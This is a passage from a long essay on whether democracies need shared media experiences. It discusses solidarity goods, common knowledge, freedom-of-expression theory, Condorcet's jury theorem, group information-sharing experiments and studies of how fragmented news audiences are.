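| Solitary | Stays the same | A cup of coffee in the morning |
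| Solidarity | Rises, sometimes only up to a certain number | A presidential debate |
| Exclusivity | Falls, sometimes only down to a certain level | A quiet beach |
| Demi-solidarity | Rises and then falls | A restaurant, which can be too empty or too full |

A curve may level off. Someone watching a presidential debate may want to know that millions of others are watching without caring how many millions, and a person who likes solitude won't mind another hundred people on a beach that is already packed. The curve depends on the person as well as the good. One professor likes the staff common room full, another likes it empty, and a third doesn't care how many people are there. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit therefore call something a solidarity good when its value to many people rises with the number of others who enjoy it.

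Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give several reasons why a programme might be worth more to each viewer when more people watch it. People can talk about it the next day, they feel reassured that enjoying it is respectable, and some simply like company. The reason affects whether people need the same text. They distinguish between sharing a single thing, such as the broadcast of a match, and sharing only a kind of thing, such as a drink after a conference, where it doesn't matter that everyone has a separate glass. In Sarkar's example, Maya and her colleague had each seen a different film about Everest. They could enjoy the feeling of a common interest and still have trouble discussing what the narrator said.

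Solidarity goods can spread very fast or not at all. Suppose 100 people in a society of 3,000 will watch a programme whatever others do. Another 400 will watch if at least 100 others do, 1,000 more if at least 500 do, and the remaining 1,500 if at least 1,500 do. The first 100 bring in the 400, the resulting 500 bring in the 1,000, and the resulting 1,500 bring in everybody else. If ten of the first 100 had lost interest, the audience would have stayed at 90, even though the tastes of the other 2,900 people had not changed.

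### Watching the moon

The same difficulty can arise between two people. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit imagine that both would enjoy looking at a full moon together in the middle of the night, but each must decide separately whether to get up. Each values watching together at 5, sleeping at 4 whatever the other does, and watching alone at 3. In the table, the first number in each pair is your payoff and the second is the other person's.

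| | The other watches | The other sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| You watch | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| You sleep | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both watch, neither gains by going back to bed, because 4 is less than 5. If both sleep, neither gains by getting up alone, because 3 is less than 4. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both people prefer watching together. Someone who doesn't know the other's plans and wants to avoid the worst result will sleep, because sleeping guarantees 4 while watching risks 3.

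The choice depends on how likely the other person is to get up. If the probability is *p*, watching is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than the 4 from sleeping only when *p* is above one half. A small change to the numbers connects the game with Sunstein's worry about filtering. Suppose each person has something better than sleep to turn to, such as a private entertainment worth 4.8. Watching together is still the best outcome for both, but each now needs to be more than 90% sure that the other will get up. If the entertainment is worth 5.5, neither has any reason to watch the moon, and by their own standards they have lost nothing. Better private choices can thus end a shared experience that everybody would rather have kept, or replace one that people no longer want, and falling audiences alone don't show which has happened.

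A million people cannot solve the original problem by talking for a minute, as two neighbours can. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think a government may help them coordinate by declaring a holiday or advertising a programme. Once people expect the rest to take part, they want to take part too, so nobody has to force them.

This justifies a signal only where people prefer the shared outcome. Someone who values watching together at 3.5 and sleep at 4 has no reason to get up after the announcement, and a law that forced him out of bed would make him worse off. Any large country will have such people. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit separately argue for doing more, because shared experiences may benefit people who took no part in them, for instance by making citizens more willing to help one another. They therefore suggest public subsidies for good programmes, and say that a more aggressive role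 for law may sometimes be justified in principle. Supporting that argument requires evidence about the benefits to others, which the moon game cannot provide.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also warn that a solidarity good may be bad. Drug-taking, dangerous driving and racial discrimination can all be more attractive when others join in. Many believers value worship more in a full church, but a state may not force people to attend, because that would violate their rights. Some groups enjoy a good more only if outsiders are absent, which may lead to conflict. They add that solitary and exclusive goods protect variety and "experiments in living", a phrase that goes back to Mill.

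### Why the announcement has to be public

The government's announcement of the full moon works only if each person knows that the others heard it. The game theorist Michael Chwe wrote *Rational Ritual* (2001) about this requirement. In one of his examples, two friends are on a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement shouts that he is going for a drink. Both would like to join him, but each would rather stay on the bus with the other than get off alone. If their eyes meet as he shouts, they can both get off. Otherwise, even if both heard him, they may stay on because neither is sure that the other did.

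A private message to each moon-watcher would leave them in the same position. Adding "your neighbour has received this too" would help a little, but the neighbour might not have been told the same about the watcher. A public announcement settles all these doubts at once by creating common knowledge. The requirement is less demanding in practice than in theory, because people do not reason through an endless series of steps, and most would probably get up after one or two. But a summary written for one reader, with no sign of what anyone else has received, does not provide even the first step.

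Chwe used the idea to explain why rituals are public and repetitive, and why some meeting places seat people in a circle, where they can see one another watching. He also applied it to advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, and a new kind of computer is a safer purchase if other people are buying it. Chwe found that makers of such goods tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and to pay more for each viewer. This fits his theory, but advertisers might also pay extra because popular programmes reach people who watch little else.

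Common knowledge cannot be enough to make a public democratic, since it serves a dictator's parade as well as an election. Spiekermann still expects a public sphere to produce it, and he argued in 2020 that social media make this harder, partly because much discussion has moved into closed groups that outsiders cannot observe. He adds that he has not shown that the mass media did better. He has good reason to be cautious, because viewers of a national broadcast learn what the others have heard, but seldom what the others think, let alone whether they think it in good faith.

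### Schudson on everyday life

Michael Schudson, a sociologist who had written a history of American citizenship, agreed with Sunstein that a democracy needs common experience but disagreed about where it comes from. "What makes for common experience is common experience", he wrote in his reply in Boston Review. He argued that people can discuss health policy because they all have bodies that fall ill. Most Americans also share a language, Thanksgiving, the weekend, years of school, a hazy idea that they have rights, and places such as McDonald's, Pizza Hut and Blockbuster video shops. He thought these shared experiences were not declining and might even be growing, and that the mass media had only a modest influence compared with them.

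In 2018 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica tested how accurately a computer could guess an American's sex, race, income, education or politics from what the person watched, bought or believed, or how they spent their time. If groups had been drifting apart, the guesses should have become more accurate over the decades, but mostly they did not. The main exceptions were in social attitudes, where liberals and conservatives had moved apart, as had rich and poor. This supports Schudson's view that shared life was holding up, but not his suggestion that it was growing. Because the method compares groups, it would miss a change in which everyone came to have less in common with everyone else.

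Schudson's list does well by Chwe's standard. Everybody in America knows that everybody else knows when Thanksgiving is, and few broadcasts have been so widely known. But such knowledge concerns things that stay the same from year to year. Lippmann's islanders shared a daily life but did not know that their countries had gone to war. Shared illness gives people a reason to care about a health bill, but they cannot learn from it what is in the bill or when the vote is.

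Some of the items also depend on texts. Americans learn that they have rights largely from the Constitution and lessons about it, and Schudson himself mentions how similar the school curriculum is across the country. Blockbuster's customers used the same chain of shops but rented different films.

Schudson also argued that the internet would serve democracy best by bringing people together in person. Susan Myrland, a computer consultant in San Diego, ran an email list for local organisations, and he noticed that many of the messages were about the libraries, churches and clubs that gave the public access to computers. He offered coffee and bagels if she would organise a meeting. Thirty-five people came in September 1999, and the group they formed was still meeting when he wrote. He says none of this would have happened without the list, and much of it would not have happened without the meeting.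 An email list, however, sends every subscriber the same message, and the subscribers know this. Much like Tocqueville's associations, the San Diego group began with people who had read the same thing and could find out from it who else was interested.

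## 1995 to 2013: The case for choosing for oneself

Some writers welcomed the change that Sunstein feared. They thought that readers who pick their own news gain a freedom that editors used to exercise for them, and that the old common texts had served some people much better than others. Two other arguments for varied reading, largely unrelated to Sunstein, were that a text does not help people who cannot use it, and that a group may judge better if its members have read different things.

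### Scanlon's listener

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon published "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" in 1972, long before anyone could personalise a newspaper. He asked why a state should tolerate harmful speech, and answered by limiting the reasons a state may give for restricting speech rather than listing the kinds of speech it must protect. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, set out what he called the Millian Principle, which rules out two justifications. A state may not restrict speech on the ground that it harms listeners by giving them false beliefs. Nor may it do so because listeners might then do something harmful, if the speech contributed only by persuading them that the act was worth doing.

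Suppose a pamphlet urges residents to withhold their taxes until the council reopens the swimming pool. Scanlon's principle forbids the council to suppress the pamphlet on the grounds that it might persuade people. But Scanlon would let a state stop someone publishing a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people the means to do harm rather than a reason to do it.

Scanlon derives the principle from the view that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still thinking of themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. She can allow the state to make her obey a law, but not to control what she hears about whether the law deserves obedience, because she would then have no independent basis for judging it. The principle therefore protects people mainly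 as listeners, and speakers benefit because listeners need them.

Defenders of personalised news can draw on this principle. If readers are the judges of what they hear, a government cannot ban the Daily Me on the ground that subscribers will end up misinformed. But the principle only limits what states may restrict. A government may still pay for a public broadcaster, and Scanlon thought that a state could also act to distribute access to the means of expression more fairly.

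Scanlon later mostly disowned his 1972 argument, as Godfrey-Smith (2026) admits while defending a version of it in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. Scanlon's later paper, *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression*, weighs the interests of participants, audiences and bystanders, and treats the right as a means of serving them. An audience has an interest in good conditions for forming its beliefs as well as in being left alone. He wrote there that freedom of expression "requires affirmative protection for expression, not just the absence of interference", which brings him closer to Sunstein.

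Godfrey-Smith would keep protection and non-interference apart. By interference he means coercion or constraint, so polite argument does not count. A man who filters every socialist out of his news therefore does not interfere with them, however little he learns, as long as he does not try to stop them speaking to others.

### Volokh's newspaper

In *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995), Eugene Volokh, a law professor who also wrote software, predicted that computers would give listeners this kind of control in practice. He started from the cost of publishing. A million Americans might want to read a libertarian or a socialist columnist, but if they live all over the country, no city has enough of them for its newspaper to run the column. Once delivery costs almost nothing, a columnist with 30,000 subscribers paying about $7.50 a year each could earn $150 a day.

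He also expected newspapers to change. They give everybody the same stories, he argued, because printing is cheap only when a press makes many identical copies. Without that constraint, a reader could order the top twenty international stories with extra news from Africa, five stories on science, ten on law, news of football and the Los Angeles Dodgers, and ten stories picked at random for surprise. Until then, readers who did not care about the prosecution of O. J. Simpson had to get past it to reach the rest of the news.

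If Volokh is right about printing, nobody designed the common front page for the good of democracy, and readers who abandon it are not breaking any agreement. Volokh still thought it was valuable, for much the same reasons as Sunstein. He expected people who chose for themselves to know more about what interested them and perhaps to have less common ground. "Every reader, of course, has a right to be closed-minded", he wrote. In a note to this passage, which he reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025), he compares the worry about losing common ground with an old one about private schools, which give parents more control but may weaken a common culture.

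Some early evidence supported the hopeful side. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues gave people a compact disc of campaign material to explore as they liked, and recorded what they looked at. Iyengar reports in *Cynicism and Choice* that using the disc made people more interested in the campaign, more likely to vote and more confident that they had some influence. But all the participants had the same disc, so the study shows the benefit of letting people choose what to look at in one collection, which is not quite what Volokh predicted.

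Volokh (2021), in *What Cheap Speech Has Done*, was less cheerful: "Oligarchy, how quickly many have come to miss you!" In the introduction, also posted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he says that the old publishers kept out a lot of good material and a lot of bad. They had reputations to protect and money that a libelled person could sue for. Somebody who spreads lies about a former lover online may have neither, so courts have turned to injunctions and prosecutors to criminal charges, including some twenty to thirty criminal libel cases a year. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Return to Intermediary Control*, he adds that he once expected cheap speech to free speakers from companies that restrict what people publish, but it has revived demands for such restrictions. These problems mostly concern speakers and tell us less about whether listeners choose badly, though a hoax does need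 people willing to pass it on.

### Preferences and the options on offer

Sunstein replies that the argument from liberty takes people's preferences as given, although what people want depends partly on what they have been offered. Someone who has only seen game shows may ask for more of them, and a service that supplies them will satisfy him without making him any freer. Metapsychology's *Republic.com 2.0*, a review of the second edition of Sunstein's book, quotes his condition that people form their desires with enough information and "an appropriately wide and diverse range of options". Sunstein fears the Big Brother of Orwell's *1984*, but also a society like that of Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose contented citizens are "choice-happy" and only formally free.

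Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone unconsciously adjusts it to what is available, like the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with the theorist Jon Elster that this undermines autonomy. Colburn argues that it does so because the influence is hidden, and people have not decided for themselves on a preference if they cannot see what produced it.

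Options shape every preference, which is a problem for Sunstein's claim. Viewers who grew up with three networks got into the habit of watching the evening news because it was on, and a professor who recommends serious documentaries also formed his tastes from the options he had. If limited options discredit the football fan's filter, they also discredit the news habit that Sunstein wants to preserve. He therefore needs a way to tell well-formed preferences from badly formed ones that does not depend on whether he approves of them. His own test, a wide range of options, favours the internet, which offers far more than three networks did. He can fairly answer that having options is different from encountering them, and that people need some encounters they did not choose. But his claim about freedom then depends on his claim about filtering.

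Even if the claim is true, governments might have to treat adults like children to act on it. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and some possible measures are more paternalistic than others. A state that pays for a good documentary adds an option without taking football off the air or making anyone watch the documentary, though taxpayers who prefer football may resent the cost.

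Setting a default is a more doubtful case. Volokh planned to give a standard mix of stories to subscribers who could not be bothered to choose, and somebody would have to decide what went into it. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler argue that since starting points inevitably influence people, institutions should use them to steer people towards what is good for them, and let them opt out. They accept that this is paternalism, though a mild kind.

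Closing the football channel, or locking the Daily Me until its owner had read the front page, would be fully paternalistic, and Sunstein's claim about preferences does not justify it. An official who knows that a desire arose in poor conditions still does not know what the person would otherwise have wanted. Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, raises a similar difficulty about Sunstein and Thaler, whose planner would have to follow preferences too idealised to guide anyone in practice.

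Sunstein's better defence is that a citizen's ignorance affects other people, because she votes. Thomas Nagel's *Information Cocoons* explains that Sunstein's book sets two values against each other. Consumer sovereignty is each person's right to say and hear what he wants. Political sovereignty requires some access to a common forum, even if that means imposing on people's attention. Nagel calls the word "consumer" tendentious, with good reason, since Scanlon's listener is making judgements rather than purchases. But if people owe their neighbours some attention to public questions, asking for it is no more paternalistic than calling them for jury service.

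The next objection was that the measures would not work. Sunstein looked at sixty political websites and found that nine linked to opponents and thirty-five to allies. He hoped that more would link to opponents. Powe (2003), in *Disease and Cure?*, replied that if a few links could keep a democracy healthy, it must be in pretty good shape already, and that readers who ignored their opponents' newspapers could just as easily ignore the links. Powe also noted that Sunstein accepted, in an afterword to the paperback, that the internet was on balance good for democracy.

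In *Philippic.com*, Hunter (2002) disputed almost every step of Sunstein's book. He argued that people had always filtered their media without a terrifying rise in extremism, that the research on group polarisation did not support Sunstein's conclusion, and that filtering out everything unwanted was close to science fiction. The last objection is weaker now that software can recognise the political slant of an article. Researchers have since studied his claim about older filtering by measuring audiences.

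### The Daily Them

Anupam Chander, in *Whose Republic?*, grants that Americans used to share experiences and asks whose experiences they were. One study he cites found that the characters young viewers saw on prime-time television were overwhelmingly able-bodied, single, heterosexual white men under forty. Latinos made up 3% of the characters, while the census counted about one in eight Americans as Hispanic. For many members of minorities, he says, the mass media provided a "Daily Them". Sunstein had suggested that having a single television channel helped Israel's democracy because everyone discussed the same issues, though he found the policy troubling. Chander wonders whether Muslim and Christian Israelis would agree that the channel set a shared agenda.

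Sunstein reports that more than half of the ten programmes most popular with African-Americans were among the ten least popular with whites. He treats this as a sign of division to come, but it also helps the argument here, because it shows that network television was already less of a shared experience than its defenders supposed.

Chander then uses the theory of group polarisation against Sunstein. If hearing mostly from people who agree makes a group more extreme, the majority is at risk too, since the mass media keep repeating its views to it. The same media push minorities towards conformity. Minorities also find it hard to isolate themselves, because the majority's culture is all around them. When Sunstein worries about "extreme" groups, Chander asks who decides what counts as extreme, since people usually judge it by distance from dominant opinion.

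The internet at least let members of minorities find one another. Chander describes a gay fifteen-year-old whose nearest support group was an hour and a half away by car. He was too young to drive and afraid to ask his parents. He typed "gay" and "teen" into a search engine and found thousands of others like him. His town presumably had a newspaper that everybody read, but it had not helped him find them. Chander concludes that governments should worry less about common encounters than about people without internet access.

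Jacobs, another supporter of minority media, was less hopeful about the technology. He had studied African-American newspapers, and pointed out that television had done much more damage to papers like the *Chicago Defender* than to the *New York Times*. Small publications attract less advertising, so they adapt more slowly, and most Black newspapers still had no website. He also doubted that readers who found news agency reports on their AOL home page would look for anything else. He supported Sunstein's idea of links, provided the large sites used them to send readers to minority publications.

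Chander's premises also bring him closer to Sunstein than he admits. He borrows from the philosopher Charles Taylor the view that people form their identities in dialogue with others, so a society harms a group by misrepresenting it. A website where Sikh Americans meet gives them company and a place to describe themselves, but it does little to correct what their neighbours think, because the neighbours do not read it. Only something that both groups see can do that, and Chander's complaint about prime-time television matters because so many people were watching.

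The argument from fairness is therefore an objection to a particular set of common texts and the people who chose them, and someone who accepts it could still want better common texts. Chander could fairly reply that minorities had waited long enough. When he wrote, the Senate had no Black or Latino member after two centuries of shared experience. Fraser's combination of separate arenas and a wider one would meet both complaints, but it still requires the wider arena to include the separate ones.

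### Texts that some readers cannot use

A printed newspaper excludes blind residents as well as those who cannot read its language. Defenders of the general-interest press could overlook this because these people had never been part of its audience. Governments gradually accepted that one version was not enough. The United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people, adopted in 2006, requires states to provide information meant for the general public in accessible formats, promptly and at no extra cost. In June 2013 negotiators in Marrakesh agreed a treaty that lets organisations make braille, audio and large-print copies of books, and send them abroad, without asking the copyright holder.

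How much a text explains also matters. In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and colleagues gave school pupils different versions of a text about heart disease, some of which spelled out how each point connected with the next, while others left readers to work it out. Pupils who knew little about the subject learned more from the fuller versions. Pupils who already knew a good deal did better with the gaps on questions that tested understanding and not just memory, apparently because they had to think harder. No version was best for everybody, so writing more simply for the whole public would not solve the problem either.

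These points are hard to dispute, but a text fitted to a reader can still be common, depending on what changes. A braille edition has the same words, and a good translation comes close enough. A simplified version keeps the subject but may lose the detail that other people are arguing about. If the easy version of the story about the swimming pool reports only that repairs are too expensive, its reader will not be able to ask why a boiler costs two million. Whoever simplified the story has also decided how much she can cope with, and may have guessed too low. Editors can limit the damage by keeping the main figures and disputed claims in every version and by letting readers see the full one. The argument from fit supports giving neighbours different versions of the same story, but does not justify telling only one of them about the pool.

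### A hundred and one voters

Mill hoped that people would benefit from living among others who thought differently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had shown in 1785 that such a hope has a mathematical basis under certain conditions. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same probability, *p*, of being right, and *p* is above one half. They also judge independently, so whatever the correct answer is, one person's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

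Three people who are each right 60% of the time are all right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters, *n*, one adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

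Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With 101 voters the answer is about 98%. Errors on both sides mostly cancel out, while the voters' slight tendency towards the truth adds up.

Now suppose that all 101 read the same article, which is right 60% of the time, and believe it. They all vote the same way, so the majority is also right 60% of the time, no better than a single voter. If they split fairly evenly between three independent newspapers and each follows the one they read, they do as well as three voters. Varied reading helps only when the sources are independent, so three papers that print the same agency report count as one source.

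A defender of common texts can make two replies. First, the theorem works in reverse when people are more often wrong than right. If each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and they would do far better to trust one article that is right 60% of the time. Second, the theorem assumes that everyone votes on the same question, which requires something like a shared agenda, and that the question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether the pool's boiler can be repaired, but there may not be one to whether the town should spend its money on swimmers or on buses.

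The assumption of independence is unrealistic even without newspapers. In 2013 the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann pointed out that voters share circumstances and evidence even if they never meet. If a surveyor misreads the gauge on a boiler, everyone who relies on that reading will tend to make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that votes are independent once such common influences are held fixed. Voters' reliability then varies with the problem, and on some problems the evidence misleads most of them. They show that if people are reliable more often than they are misled, larger groups still do better than small ones, but their chance of being right rises towards a ceiling that is usually below certainty.

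Suppose that on three questions out of four the available evidence is good, and each person is right 70% of the time. On the fourth the evidence is misleading, and each person is right only 30% of the time. Each person is then right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote of 101 people would get nearly all the questions with good evidence right and nearly all the others wrong, so it would be right about 75% of the time. A vote of a million people would do no better.

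| How 101 people reach their views | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| All follow one text that is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| They divide between three independent texts, each right 60% of the time | 65% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| From shared evidence that misleads them on one question in four | 75% |

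Only better evidence can raise the ceiling, as when a reporter gets a second surveyor to read the gauge. Personalised editions that rearrange the same reports would not raise it. So the theorem supports having many people investigate independently, but has much less bearing on how many different things each citizen should read.

### What only one member knew

Condorcet's voters do not talk to one another. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups that did. They asked groups of four students to act as a political caucus and choose the best of three candidates for student president. They had written sixteen facts about each candidate. Eight of the facts about candidate A were good, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

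In some groups every member read the whole file, while in others each member read only part of it, though the four together had all of it. In one version of the divided file, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each person. Each also saw all four of B's good points and one of its bad ones, so B looked better to everybody until they compared what they had read. In another version, half the group had reason to prefer B and the other half C.

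When all the students had read the whole file, 67% preferred A before the discussion, and 83% of the groups chose A. When the facts were split among them, 23% preferred A beforehand, and only 18% of the groups chose A. The students could have found the better candidate by pooling what they knew, but they mostly discussed what they had all read and whatever favoured the candidate they already liked.

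Stasser and Titus explained part of this by probability, which can make common facts dominate a discussion even when nobody is stubborn or biased. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. If all four members know it, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so it comes up 76% of the time.

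Defenders of common texts can point out that groups did much better when all their members had read the same thing. Citizens who each know a different part of a story may never put it together by talking, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt Dewey's hope that they would. But nobody in public life gets the complete file. A front page is more like the part that every member of the divided groups had read, which was largely A's faults and B's virtues. Students given only that part would have agreed on B, and no one could have corrected them. Defenders of varied reading can add that the facts that would have changed the decision were each known to only one person, and that the common material crowded them out.

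The experiment is a hard test of conversation because the students did not know who had read what. In 1995 Stasser and Dennis Stewart found that groups brought up more of the facts known to only one member when the researchers announced beforehand which member knew most about which candidate. People who subscribe to different newspapers often know who reads what, so a neighbour can ask the one who takes the financial paper about the council's loan. If everyone had a personalised edition, the neighbour would not know whom to ask.

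## 2007 to 2026: Evidence from television, newspapers and the web

Sunstein expected people with hundreds of channels to have less in common than people with three, and treated this as arithmetic. Suppose two neighbours each pick ten news stories at random. If there are only 20 stories, the second neighbour can avoid the first one's ten only by picking exactly the ten that are left, and the odds against that are about 185,000 to one. A larger pool makes it much easier to miss. With *N* stories, the chance that she misses all of his is

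P(no story in common) = (*N* − 10)/*N* × (*N* − 11)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − 19)/(*N* − 9)

because her first pick has to miss his ten, her second has to miss them among the stories that remain, and so on for ten picks.

| Stories available | Average number in common | Chance of at least one in common |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | more than 99.99% |
| 100 | 1 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | about 0.01% |

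People don't pick stories at random. If half the public reads about a plane crash, there is a 25% chance that two strangers have both read about it (½ × ½), even if there are a million other stories. The chance falls faster than the audience does. If only a quarter of the public reads about the crash, the chance drops to about 6%. If ten stories each reach 30% of the public, two strangers have a 61% chance of sharing at least one, provided that reading one story doesn't make people more or less likely to read another. What two people have in common therefore depends mostly on how many people the most popular works reach, and very little on how many works exist.

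The same calculation gives a baseline for the age of network television. According to *No news is good news*, a paper on American broadcast news, the combined news audience of ABC, CBS and NBC fifty years ago was over 80 million, or about two-thirds of eligible voters. If the three networks had equal shares and nobody watched two bulletins, two voters picked at random had a 44% chance of both having seen network news, but only a 15% chance of having seen the same bulletin.

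### Neuman's forecast and the overlap studies

In *The Future of the Mass Audience*, Neuman (1991) predicted that fragmentation would be "modest", five years before Katz warned that new channels were destroying television's shared public space. Neuman had worked for years with planners at the three networks, Time Warner, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Their companies paid for much of the research and had reason to welcome his prediction, but his argument doesn't depend on their interests. A drama costs about as much to make for ten thousand viewers as for ten million, so producers keep seeking large audiences, and viewers are creatures of habit. The cost argument weakened once anyone with a phone could film and publish a video.

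Ratings alone cannot show whether he was right. If one channel reaches half the population and another reaches 5%, the small channel's viewers may watch nothing else, or they may all watch the big channel too. James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek (2012) measured this overlap for American audiences in March 2009. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review of such studies, gives their sample as 98 television channels and 138 internet brands. For each pair of outlets, they compared the share of people who used both with the share expected by chance, which would be 2.5% for outlets reaching 50% and 5%. They linked two outlets if more people used both than chance would predict. Almost every outlet was linked to almost every other, so the small outlets did not have separate audiences.

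The result is good evidence that the country's audiences are not sealed off from one another. It is weaker evidence that people see much of the same material, because the data could count watching a channel for one minute in a month, or spending one second on a website, as use. People who use the same site also may not see the same page, as with Yahoo's visitors in 2001.

A subtler weakness of the comparison with chance is that it can link two outlets merely because some people follow the news and others don't. Suppose half the population follows no news, and each person in the other half has a 40% chance of using outlet A and, independently, a 40% chance of using outlet B. Each outlet then reaches 20% of the whole population, so one would expect 4% to use both by chance, but 8% do. The method would link A and B even though nobody has any special tendency to combine them. A dense network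 may therefore mean that most people mix their sources, or that keen followers of the news use nearly everything while other people use very little.

Fletcher and Nielsen (2017), in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, applied the method to six countries, using a survey from early 2016. They asked people which news outlets they had used in the past week, online and offline, and excluded anyone who followed news less than once a month. They kept the 14 most popular outlets in each country and linked two outlets only if their audience overlap exceeded chance by a statistically significant margin. Spain had 93% of the possible links, the United States 87% and France 80%. Britain and Denmark, which have strong public broadcasters, had the lowest shares, although Fletcher and Nielsen had expected them to have the highest.

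For four of the countries they also report the reach of the most popular outlet, so one can calculate the chance that two randomly chosen news users both used it that week.

| Country | Possible links present | Most popular outlet and its weekly reach | Chance that two news users both used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | Fox News, 37% | 14% |
| Germany | 73% | ARD, 56% | 32% |
| Denmark | 56% | DR, 78% | 61% |
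| United Kingdom | 44% | BBC, 78% | 60% |

The country that looks most fragmented in the second column is close to the top in the last. Fletcher and Nielsen suggest this is because many users of the BBC and DR had used no other source that week. The British pattern is better for someone who wants citizens to have a common text, while the Spanish one is better for someone who hopes, with Condorcet's theorem in mind, that voters will draw on independent sources. The studies of "overlap" that defenders of wide choice cite mostly measure whether people draw on independent sources.

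Fletcher and Nielsen found that online audiences overlapped more than offline ones in all six countries, though the difference was statistically significant only in Germany. This is some evidence against the view that more choice must divide people. But they had only one survey from one year, and compared online with offline audiences as a substitute for comparing past with present. Their 14 outlets also leave out the small sites where separate audiences would be most likely.

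Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen (2021), in *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers*, used surveys from seven countries and estimated that about 5% of internet news users get their online news only from within one partisan camp. In every country, this group was smaller than the group that used no online news.

### People who would rather watch something else

In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior argued that cable television and the internet had mainly divided people who like news from people who like entertainment. An American who switched on the television in the early evening around 1970 would often have found news on every network. Many viewers who would have preferred a comedy watched the news anyway and learned something, but cable later let them watch a comedy instead.

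Prior tested this with a 2002 survey of 2,358 Americans that recorded what kinds of programme they liked, whether they had cable and internet access, what they knew about politics and whether they voted. Among people with little choice of media, a taste for entertainment made little difference to knowledge or turnout. Among people with a lot of choice, news fans knew more and voted more, and entertainment fans fell behind on both. The gains of one group had hidden the losses of the other, which explained why Americans on average knew about as much as before although far more information was available.

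He also thought this could make elections more partisan without anyone changing their mind, since people who drift away from the news tend to have weaker party loyalties. Suppose 100 people vote and 40 are strong partisans. If 20 of the others lose interest and stay at home, the partisans become half the voters.

People who pay for cable may differ from people who don't in ways that a survey misses, and respondents may not describe their tastes accurately. Scholars also dispute whether the broadcast years were as good for democracy as Prior's account implies. The economist Matthew Gentzkow compared places that got television early with places that got it late, and reported in 2006 that its arrival had lowered turnout. He attributed this to people giving up newspapers and radio, which covered politics, especially congressional races, more fully. If he is right, television began the loss that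 Prior blames on cable, and people had switched to the common bulletin because they preferred it.

### How many have left

Newer data come from meters on television sets, which don't rely on people's memories. Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues (2023), in *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news*, followed an average of about 115,000 American viewers a month from January 2016 to October 2022. The share who watched at least half an hour of television news a month, or about a minute a day, fell from 73% to 47%, so the chance that two random viewers had both done so fell from 53% to 22%.

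Cable took only a small part of that audience. At the end of the period, about 50% more people still got most of their television news from ABC, CBS and NBC than from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. Most of the viewers who left the broadcast networks stopped watching news altogether.

The same researchers sorted more than 13 million short passages from the six channels' news programmes into 24 topics. For the whole decade, the three broadcast networks gave each topic similar amounts of time and used similar language, so their viewers got much the same news. The higher figure of 44% in the 1970s calculation above is therefore probably the better one to use for recent network bulletins too.

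The language of cable news moved away from that of the broadcast networks. *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a listener could tell which of two sources was speaking from a single word or pair of words on a given topic. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance. The cable channels' average score against the broadcast networks began at around 0.54 and rose by about 0.016, with Fox News moving furthest. Small differences in the score matter because they add up over many words. In earlier work on speeches in Congress, a rise from 0.52 to 0.54 meant that someone who listened for one minute would guess the speaker's party correctly 73% of the time instead of 54%. Straight news reports on cable had diverged at least as much as the opinion shows, which matters because viewers are more likely to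 take reports as plain fact.

People who gave up television news may have been reading news on their phones, which the meters did not record. The panel also lost households that replaced cable with streaming. Yang and González-Bailón (2025), in *More platforms, less attention to news*, partly addressed this gap with data from the ratings company Nielsen on the television viewing and desktop browsing of about 55,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. Only about 10% used television, news websites and YouTube for news. They were older, better educated and mostly men. People who spent more time on news in one place generally spent more in the others as well, so the web was adding to the news consumption of people who already followed a lot of news. This pattern can make an audience network look dense even when many people are hardly in it. However, the data exclude phones and are now at least seven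 years old.

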